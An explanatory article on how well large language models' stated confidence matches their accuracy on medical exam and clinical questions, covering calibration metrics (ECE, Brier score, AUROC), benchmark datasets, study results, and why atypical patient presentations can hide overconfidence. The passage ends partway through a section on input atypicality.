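# Calibrating Language Models' Confidence on Medical Questions, Especially in Atypical Cases

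## What calibrated confidence means for a medical answer

Doctors, students and patients increasingly put medical questions to large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Along with an answer, a model can state how likely the answer is to be right, such as "85%", and this number is called its stated confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. Forecasters and medical statisticians studied calibration long before language models existed, and they developed the usual measures of it.

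An exam question shows how a model's stated confidence could be useful. The question comes from MedQA, a test set that Jin, Pan and colleagues compiled from medical board examinations for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). A 27-year-old man comes to urgent care after three days of pain on urination. He had unprotected sex on a recent trip to Cancún. He has no sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but a urine culture is negative. The question asks for the most likely cause and offers chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia. Suppose a model chooses it and states a confidence of 90%.

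If a model's 90% confidence is reliable, about nine in ten answers given at that level will be right. That may be enough for a clinician to start treatment the same day while a specific test for chlamydia is under way. The same answer at 55% would be a reason to look further before treating. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote that an automated system should pass control to human doctors when its confidence in a diagnosis is low. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, suggest that a well-calibrated score could trigger human review. Both ideas fail if the confidence is unreliable. If answers given at 90% are right only 60% of the time, a clinician who acts on them treats four patients in ten for the wrong disease and gets no warning. If a model gives 55% to answers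 that are nearly always right, patients get tests they do not need.

The 90% is the probability that the answer is correct. Because the answer here is a diagnosis, 90% is also the probability that the man has chlamydia. If the question had asked which drug to give, 90% would be the probability that the model had picked the right drug.

### How a model produces the answer and the number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the question into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every position from that list and the lists at earlier positions, so the list at the word "culture" comes to include information about the patient described before it. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. It typically contains thousands of numbers, few of which have an obvious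 meaning on their own.

From the final hidden state at the last position, the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. The answer "Chlamydia trachomatis" comes out piece by piece in this way.

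A language model's stated confidence is text it generates when researchers ask how confident it is. Nothing in the procedure forces a stated "90%" to equal the softmax probability of the option the model chose. Boie and colleagues asked in two steps. They first told the model that it was an experienced physician and requested an explanation and an option letter, then presented the question again with the answer and requested a score from 0 to 100. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, used a simpler baseline prompt that requests the answer and a confidence level together. The two prompts may yield different numbers for the same question, as may two runs of the same prompt if the output is sampled randomly.

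Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read its hidden states, but the makers of most commercial models release only the text, sometimes with some token probabilities. Qin and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to prompting for models such as GPT-4.

### The three common test sets

Measuring calibration takes questions whose answers somebody already knows, and three collections recur in this research.

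MedQA's questions come from real and mock board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Some ask for a single fact, but many describe a patient at length, like the man above, and the average question is about 117 tokens long. Jin and colleagues randomly removed one wrong option from each American question, leaving one right option out of four, so blind guessing scores 25% on average.

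The questions in MedMCQA are much shorter, at about 13 tokens on average. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 of them from mock tests and from two Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. They cover 21 subjects and again have four options. The dataset uses the mock tests for training, the NEET PG questions for development and the 6,150 AIIMS PG questions for testing. Near-duplicates were removed from the development and test sets, since training on a question inflates a model's score on it. An average over this test set gives some fields much more weight than others. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts 1,203 test questions on dentistry and only 372 labelled "Medicine".

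*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model reads research, using articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model receives the question and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. In the statin study, 16% of the patients on statins developed the arrhythmia, compared with 33% of the others, so the answer is yes. Two medical trainees, only one of whom saw the articles' conclusions, labelled 1,000 such questions, 500 of which form the test set. They discussed their disagreements and dropped the questions they could not settle. Since 55.2% of the labels are "yes", a model that always answers yes is right more than half the time.

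An answer counts as right if it matches the answer key. In the two examination sets, the key is the examiners' choice of the best option, and no laboratory confirmed the diagnosis of the man with painful urination. In PubMedQA, the key is the study's own conclusion, so a model can be marked right about statins even if later trials overturn the finding. On a multiple-choice test, 90% confidence also assumes that one of the listed options is correct, whereas a clinician seeing a real patient has no such list. For this reason, Boie and colleagues caution that results on MedMCQA may not carry over to open-ended clinical reasoning.

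### Calibration and the calibration curve

Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the right answer, and $\hat{P}$ is the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, the fraction that are right is $p$. For example, out of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right.

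No finite test can check this for every possible $p$, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Plotting accuracy on the vertical axis against average confidence on the horizontal axis gives the calibration curve, or reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because accuracy there is lower than confidence. The basic curve doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a large dip may be based on only a few questions.

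Calibration is a property of a group of answers, and a model can be well calibrated on the whole group but poorly calibrated on part of it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence. Of these, 80 concern textbook patients, and 70 of those are right. The other 20 concern patients who lack the usual features of their disease, and only 10 of those are right. Calibration is perfect overall because 80 of the 100 answers are right, but only 50% of the answers about the unusual patients are right. In *Calibration*, a guide to clinical risk prediction, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use the term "strong calibration" only when predicted and observed risks agree for every combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as a utopian goal. Most published calibration figures for language models are for the weaker, pooled kind.

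### Three scores for ten answers

A small example shows how the three common scores work. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at confidence 0.9 and five at confidence 0.6, and gets three right in each group.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by their size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

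$B_m$ is the $m$-th group and $n$ is the total number of answers. The group at 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.6, so its gap is 0.3. The group at 0.6 has no gap. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, but the curve does. The estimate is also unreliable when the groups are small, which is a practical problem in tests on rare kinds of patients.

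The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85. The Brier score is the average, 0.285, and lower scores are better.

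Brier (1950) introduced the score at the United States Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, to grade rain forecasts without tempting forecasters to write down anything other than what they believed. He remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". His version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the formula above. The squared difference rewards honest forecasts. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero at $p = q$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states the true chance.

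The third score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}\}}{n_{\text{right}} \times n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

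The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6 in six pairs, the reverse is true in another six, and the remaining twelve are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5. This is the value that coin flips would give, because answers at 0.9 were right exactly as often as answers at 0.6.

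### Why one constant cannot repair both

If the model instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, its confidence would equal its accuracy, because six of the ten answers are right. The ECE would drop from 0.15 to 0, the best possible score. But all 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer would be ties, so AUROC would still be 0.5. A clinician with time to double-check only four of the ten answers couldn't use the confidences to choose which four.

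The Brier score partly reflects this, falling from 0.285 to 0.240. The difference of 0.045 equals the average squared calibration gap that the change removed (0.5 × 0.3²). The remaining 0.240 (0.6 × 0.4) is the score for stating the overall accuracy every time. Only confidences that separate right answers from wrong ones can lower it further. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a calibration study of models that predict the activity of chemical compounds, classifies ECE as an improper score because it doesn't measure this separation.

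The table adds two further variants of the same ten answers.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| All at 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Original values times 2/3 (0.6 and 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.260 | 0.5 |
| Right answers at 0.9, wrong answers at 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1.0 |

The third row shows the simplest correction for overconfidence, which is to multiply every confidence by the same constant. This lowers the ECE, and 2/3 is the best constant for these ten answers. It doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences, because multiplying them all by any positive constant preserves that order. The exception is a constant so large that it pushes several values past 1, where a cap would make them ties. To change the order, a correction has to treat some answers differently from others, which requires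 information about the individual case.

In the last row, the model is badly calibrated because it gives 80% confidence to answers that are always wrong. But it always ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so a clinician who had learned from experience to distrust anything below 85% would catch every error. The clinician would need to know the right cut-off for this particular model, though, and could not take its stated confidence at face value.

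The same problem occurs with conventional medical risk scores. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison, on two million British patients, of two scores that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The scores discriminated almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

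## How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

On medical questions, most language models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and their stated confidence is hardly lower when the answer is wrong. The size of the gap depends on the model, the subject and the wording of the request. Researchers have compared stated confidence with two other measures computed from a model's output: the probability of the answer token and the agreement among repeated answers. On exam questions, both usually identify wrong answers better than stated confidence does.

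### Three ways to get a confidence number

The cheapest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, either in the same prompt as the question or in a second one. This adds a few tokens or one call, and it works with any commercial chatbot because it needs only the model's text output. The form of the request varies a good deal between studies. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) asked for an option letter and one number from 0 to 100. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) asked for a percentage for each of the four options, adding up to 100.

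Reading a model's confidence from the probability of its answer token requires no extra text. Suppose chlamydia is option A in the exam question about the man with painful urination, and the model has just written "The correct answer is:". If the softmax probability that the next token is A is 0.72, the confidence is 0.72. This method requires access to token probabilities, and Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in May 2024 because their providers did not release them.

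The method can also mislead when the answer is longer than one token. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", was highly uncertain, but it made the other four almost certain, so the average over all five was a fairly high 0.754.

Sampling means sending the same question many times, with random draws switched on, and counting how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs choose chlamydia and two choose syphilis, the confidence is 0.8. Some researchers compute the entropy of the answers instead:

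$$H = -\sum_{k} f_k \ln f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of runs that gave answer $k$. The entropy is 0 when all ten runs agree, 0.50 for the split of eight to two, and 0.69 for an even split between two answers, so a higher value means more uncertainty. When the answers are free text, somebody first has to group those that mean the same thing, usually with another language model, and the result then goes by the name of semantic entropy. Sampling needs only text, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one.

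For a one-letter answer, sampling and token probability measure nearly the same thing. If option A has a probability of 0.72 and the program samples from the unaltered probabilities, about 72% of runs will produce A, so sampling gives a noisy estimate of the 0.72 and takes more computation. The two measures differ when the model writes out its reasoning first. The token probability then depends on one line of reasoning, whose last sentences may have nearly determined the letter, while repeated runs can follow different reasoning and reach different answers.

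Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia would all fit, but the model repeatedly answers "flu" because it overfits to common diseases.

### Stated confidence on 2,000 exam questions

Boie and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of asking models to state their confidence. They drew 100 MedMCQA questions at random from each of 20 specialties and put all 2,000 to six commercial models, using the providers' default settings. The table gives each model's average over the specialties.

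| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter, since their ECE varied across specialties with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.030, respectively. The study was descriptive and included no significance tests.

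Calibration varied more by subject than by model. Averaged over the six models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for dermatology to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was lowest and the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in the training data and that preventive medicine may have more debatable answer keys. They did not test either explanation or control for question difficulty.

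Some of each specialty's ECE is noise. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, its accuracy would still differ from 90% by chance, and its measured ECE would average about 0.024. This average would be higher if the answers fell into several confidence groups. The ECE for skin is therefore not far above what a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance, but the ECE for preventive medicine is far above it.

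Boie and colleagues also write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. That is true of a model that always states 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. But a model can also have an ECE of 0.10 because it is underconfident, or because answers it gives with 60% confidence are right half the time, and neither is a case of being confidently wrong. The ECE also doesn't show whether the models were less confident when they were wrong.

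### Confidence on right and wrong answers

Omar and colleagues tested how well twelve models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on 1,965 medical questions. They took 655 questions from official 2023 licensing examinations in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and surgery, and had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice. Two physicians checked a fifth of the rephrasings and found no change in clinical meaning.

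Averaged over the twelve models, confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. GPT-4o, one of the two most accurate models, averaged 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong. Llama-3-70B had the widest gap, at 5.9 points. Qwen2-7B, the least accurate model, was slightly more confident when wrong (76.4%) than when right (74.5%). More confident models tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.40). Several of the small gaps were statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate their significance because they count three wordings of the same question as independent questions.

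A five-point gap in confidence between right and wrong answers does little to help tell them apart when confidence varies widely. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the ranges for right and wrong answers overlapped almost completely.

Bentegeac and colleagues used AUROC to compare how well stated confidence and token probability separate right answers from wrong ones. They put 2,522 American MedQA questions to nine models and recorded each model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer letter (the token probability). The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, and they nearly always gave multiples of five. Token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence for all nine models, five of which are shown in the table.

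| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Bentegeac and colleagues looked for the cut-offs on stated confidence and token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.1-70B, 72% of wrong answers were still above the cut-off for stated confidence, compared with 9.6% for token probability. For GPT-4o, the figures were 26% and 13%. These cut-offs suit the questions used to choose them and would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

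Token probabilities were not well calibrated either. They clustered so close to the top of the scale that GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, and they too exceeded accuracy, especially in the smaller models. GPT-4o's Brier score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09, even though its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.87. For small models, token probabilities were also a weaker signal outside English. Phi-3-Mini's AUROC fell to 0.56 on questions from mainland China.

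The two studies show how much a model's stated confidence depends on how it is requested. GPT-4o was underconfident in the test by Omar and colleagues, averaging 63% confidence while answering 74% of the questions correctly. When Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a single number, it typically gave 90 or above, and its calibration curve leaned towards overconfidence. The comparison is rough because the two exams differ in difficulty. But a model that has to divide 100 points among four options will naturally give some to the options it rejects, and a clinic can't assume that a published ECE will hold for a differently worded prompt.

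### Written answers and consultations

Clinicians rarely use models to answer multiple-choice questions, so tests with longer answers are closer to real use. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) set out to extend an earlier comparison of all three signals. The earlier study gave open-ended patient cases to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, sampled each model 15 times per case, and had physicians grade the free-text answers. Agreement among the samples generally separated correct from incorrect answers best. Its top AUROC, depending on the model, was between 0.68 and 0.79 for diagnoses and between 0.56 and 0.75 for treatment choices. Llama 3 was an exception, since its stated confidence worked better for diagnoses. Measuring agreement by the similarity of the answers' wording and meaning ranked answers well, but nearly every score fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so the scores couldn't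 be read as probabilities without recalibration. The models' stated confidence was almost always too high.

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions. Of these, 870 came from six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and 940 came from five fields that tests usually neglect, such as occupational therapy. The models chose from four options and wrote a prose answer that included the chosen letter. Semantic entropy over ten samples gave the best results overall. On the common specialties, its AUROC was 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, compared with 0.66 for the average token probability. For s1.1-32B, another reasoning model, the values were 0.86 and 0.74.

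Agreement among a small model's samples can predict which of its answers are correct about as well as it does for a much larger model. In a run with more random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 42% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 78%, but both had an AUROC of about 0.87. The smaller model's ECE was worse, at 0.10 against 0.04.

Results also varied by specialty. In Testoni and Calixto's separate test of GPT-4.1, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. With 145 questions per specialty and accuracy near 90%, each AUROC is based on only about 15 wrong answers, so the exact ranking of specialties means little. The failure in speech-language pathology is clearer, since the AUROC there was 0.50 and GPT-4.1 got 31% of the questions right, barely more than by guessing.

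For the two reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that needs only one run. They counted the tokens, questions and occurrences of the word "Wait" in the model's reasoning. A regression fitted on 40% of the medical questions used these counts to predict whether the model's answer was right. On the remaining questions from common specialties, it had an AUROC of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors in both models. More frequent use of "Wait" was associated with more errors in DeepSeek-R1-70B but fewer in s1.1-32B, so each model would need its own rule.

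The main contrary result comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested 27 methods of estimating confidence on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. The models had to name a diagnosis in their own words for 171 synthetic cases written as conversations, 231 real doctor-patient dialogues and 181 MedQA cases without the answer options. They received from 1% to 100% of each case. On both sets of dialogues, asking the model for its confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses better than token probabilities or sampling did, but on MedQA sampling did best and asking did poorly.

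Ren and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose almost in step with its accuracy as it received more of the case, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all three datasets. These correlations are weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem, because each is based on only six points, one for each amount of information, and would be the same if every stated confidence were 20 points too high.

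Across the studies of exam questions, asking a model for its confidence is usually the weakest of the three signals. When the answer is a single letter, that letter's token probability is a better signal and requires no extra computation. When the answer is prose, sampling has performed best. None of these studies compared token probability and sampling at their best on the same questions. Bentegeac and colleagues did not sample, and Testoni and Calixto averaged token probabilities over long answers, where that method is weak. For consultations, asking may be the better choice, but only one benchmark with two models supports this.

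### Questions about medical images

Models that read images are at least as overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil et al., 2026) tested eight open models from three families on questions about X-rays and other scans, and measured confidence as the agreement among 20 sampled answers. All eight were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 95% confidence and 65% accuracy, and even the smallest gap, for InternVL3-8B, was 19 points. Within the same family, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones in eight of fifteen comparisons and worse in seven. Asking models for their confidence gave worse calibration on average than sampling, although for Qwen3-VL-8B stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better (an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.64 on open-ended questions). Commercial models have also been overconfident when asked. In *Zero-shot multimodal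 large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini's confidence in reading heart tracings averaged 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong.

### Whether newer models are less overconfident

The newest large models have a lower ECE than their predecessors. On the MedMCQA sample of Boie and colleagues, GPT-5 had half the ECE of GPT-4o. *Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (Gu, Wyss and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract scheduled for November, also reports that calibration improves as models evolve, but gives no figures. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, includes models released this year. It reports an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, down from 0.124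 for Claude Opus 4.1, and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, down from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5, released between the other two Opus models, had an ECE of 0.141, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, had 0.344.

Medical results for models released in 2026 are scarce. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compares Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth, with 200 responses from each. Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083, but their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109. Claude's combination of a high ECE and a low Brier score suggests that it was underconfident on this small group of diseases, because many confident errors would have raised its Brier score. Claude also marked fewer answers as high confidence than Gemini did (88 versus 128), which is consistent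 with this.

A model can have a lower ECE without being better at recognising its own mistakes. In the test by Boie and colleagues, GPT-5 was 5.4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, and its ECE was 6.4 points lower. If overconfidence accounts for the whole gap between confidence and accuracy in both models, their average stated confidence was about 97% and 98% respectively. Most of the improvement in ECE would then come from accuracy rising towards a stated confidence that was already close to 100%. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was exactly as accurate as GPT-5-mini but had an ECE a third lower, so its confidence must have matched its accuracy better.

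The few direct tests of whether newer models' stated confidence tracks their errors have had discouraging results. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports correlations between stated confidence and accuracy of −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, neither distinguishable from zero. Most AUROC figures for stated confidence come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how widely this holds among newer models. If a model states about 97% confidence on every question, its ECE will be low only on questions easy enough for it to answer about 97% correctly. On cases where its accuracy drops to 70%, its confidence will be 27 points too high.

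## Why atypical presentations strain calibration

A model is likely to be less accurate for patients whose illness does not match the textbook description, since doctors also miss these cases more often. These patients are a minority in most clinics, so a model can look well calibrated on average while its confidence is far too high for them.

### What counts as an atypical presentation

A disease's presentation is the set of symptoms, signs and test results it produces in a patient. Kostopoulou, Delaney and Munro (2008), in *Diagnostic difficulty and error in primary care*, reviewed 21 studies and found that missed diagnoses often involved atypical or nonspecific presentations. They define an atypical presentation as one with "a shortage of prototypical features". Prototypical features can be those that most patients with the disease have, those of its advanced stage, or those that textbooks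 list. An atypical presentation may also include an unexpected value, such as a normal cell count in the spinal fluid of a patient with herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain.

*Definitions and Measurements for Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader working definition. It covers deviations from the usual pattern for the final diagnosis in the patient's age, sex or race, the symptoms, the test results, or the course of the illness, including the response to treatment. Nobody can therefore be sure that a presentation is atypical until the diagnosis is known. The usual pattern also changes as medical knowledge grows. Early in the pandemic, doctors regarded loss of taste as an atypical symptom of COVID-19, but they no longer do.

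The completed review, *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025), covers 56 papers. Only 34 define or measure atypical presentations, and the definitions differ even between papers on the same disease. Harada and colleagues consider the 2008 definition comprehensive, but say that it may include many patients who are at no special risk of a missed diagnosis and that it does not grade how atypical a case is.

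They propose describing a case by four kinds of feature. Primary features are the classic ones, such as chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features are not classic but still make a doctor think of the disease, such as fluid in the lungs together with shock in a heart attack. Uncommon features occur in few patients with the disease. Chameleon features are classic signs of some other disease. A stroke that causes only psychiatric symptoms has no primary or suggestive features, and its chameleon features point towards a mental illness.

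Heart attacks show how common atypical presentations can be. An older woman who is breathless and nauseated may be having one even if her chest does not hurt. *Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000) reported on 434,877 American patients with confirmed heart attacks. One third had no chest pain, according to a summary by the University of Alabama at Birmingham. These patients were seven years older on average (74 versus 67), and more of them were women (49% versus 38%) or had diabetes (33% versus 25%). In hospital, 23% of them died, compared with 9.3% of the patients with chest pain. Their age and other illnesses probably explain part of that difference, but doctors were also less likely to diagnose a heart attack when admitting them. In a more recent registry, described in *Clinical profile of acute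 myocardial infarction*, 1.3% of patients with typical chest pain died in hospital, compared with 9.0% of those with no pain in the chest or upper abdomen.

The 2025 review by Harada and colleagues includes a stroke experiment in which 35% of physicians misdiagnosed an atypical case with mild symptoms and none misdiagnosed a typical one. In another study, 79.3% of patients whose stroke was missed had nontraditional symptoms. Across internal medicine, up to about 30% of patients may have atypical presentations. In one Japanese sample of 321 patients, 64.1% of those with a diagnostic error had atypical presentations, compared with 29.4% of the others.

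All but one of the 56 papers in the review link atypical presentations to diagnostic error or delay. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review included only papers that examined the link. People reviewing a case may also be more likely to call the presentation atypical if they know that the doctor missed the diagnosis.

The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a joint document of the main European, American and world heart societies, discourages calling heart attack symptoms "typical" or "atypical". Symptoms labelled atypical are more common among women, and the label may contribute to delayed diagnosis.

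### Rare diseases, unusual cases and unfamiliar text

An atypical presentation is an unusual form of a disease, whether the disease is rare or common. A heart attack without chest pain is an atypical presentation of a common disease, while Friedreich's ataxia, a rare inherited disease of the nervous system, presents typically when the patient's first problems are neurological. In a three-year survey of an AI-based symptom checker used in clinics, Harada and colleagues (2023) found that uncommon diseases and atypical presentations were independently associated with lower diagnostic accuracy.

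Input atypicality is how poorly an input is represented in a language model's training data, and it need not match a doctor's judgement of the patient. A classic heart attack described in one hospital's private abbreviations may be unlike most of the text the model was trained on, although the patient's presentation is typical. Conversely, a heart attack without chest pain in an older patient with diabetes is clinically atypical, but medical textbooks and examiners have warned about such cases for decades, so the model may have seen many similar descriptions.

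### How an average can hide overconfidence

In an invented example, a model answers questions about 100 patients, 90 with typical presentations and 10 with atypical ones. It gets 90% of the typical cases and 40% of the atypical ones right, and always states a confidence of 0.85.

| Patients | Right answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 typical | 81 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
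| 10 atypical | 4 | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.45 |
| All 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

Because every answer has the same confidence, all 100 fall into one group. That group's accuracy is 0.85, so the ECE is 0. But the model is overconfident by 45 points on each atypical case and underconfident by 5 points on the typical cases. These errors cancel because 90 × 0.05 = 10 × 0.45. Splitting the answers by type of patient first gives an average gap of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09. Atypical patients are a tenth of the total but account for 6 of the 15 wrong answers.

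A model that stated 0.90 for typical cases and 0.40 for atypical ones would also have an ECE of 0, but it would be much more useful. Its Brier score would be 0.105 instead of 0.1275, and its AUROC would be 0.68 instead of 0.5.

The constant model's perfect ECE also depends on the mix of patients. In a department where 30% of presentations are atypical, the same model would be right 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 75% of the time, and its ECE would be 0.10. A hospital with many older patients could therefore see worse calibration than in the model's published test.

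The model is overconfident in this example because its accuracy falls on atypical cases while its confidence stays the same. If its confidence fell by as much as its accuracy, its calibration would be no worse.

### Input atypicality and overconfidence

Evidence that confidence does not fall far enough on unusual inputs comes mainly from outside medicine. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

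$$a_X(x) = -\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y)$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible classes, which could be diagnoses. The density $P(X = x \mid Y = y)$ is high if inputs like $x$ are common among examples of class $y$. The atypicality score is the negative logarithm of the highest density across classes, so a poorer fit gives a higher score. With natural logarithms, a highest density of 0.01 gives an atypicality of 4.6, and one of 0.0001 gives 9.2. Rare classes have a separate measure, $a_Y(y) = -\log P(Y = y)$, which would be high for a rare disease even if the patient had a typical case of it.

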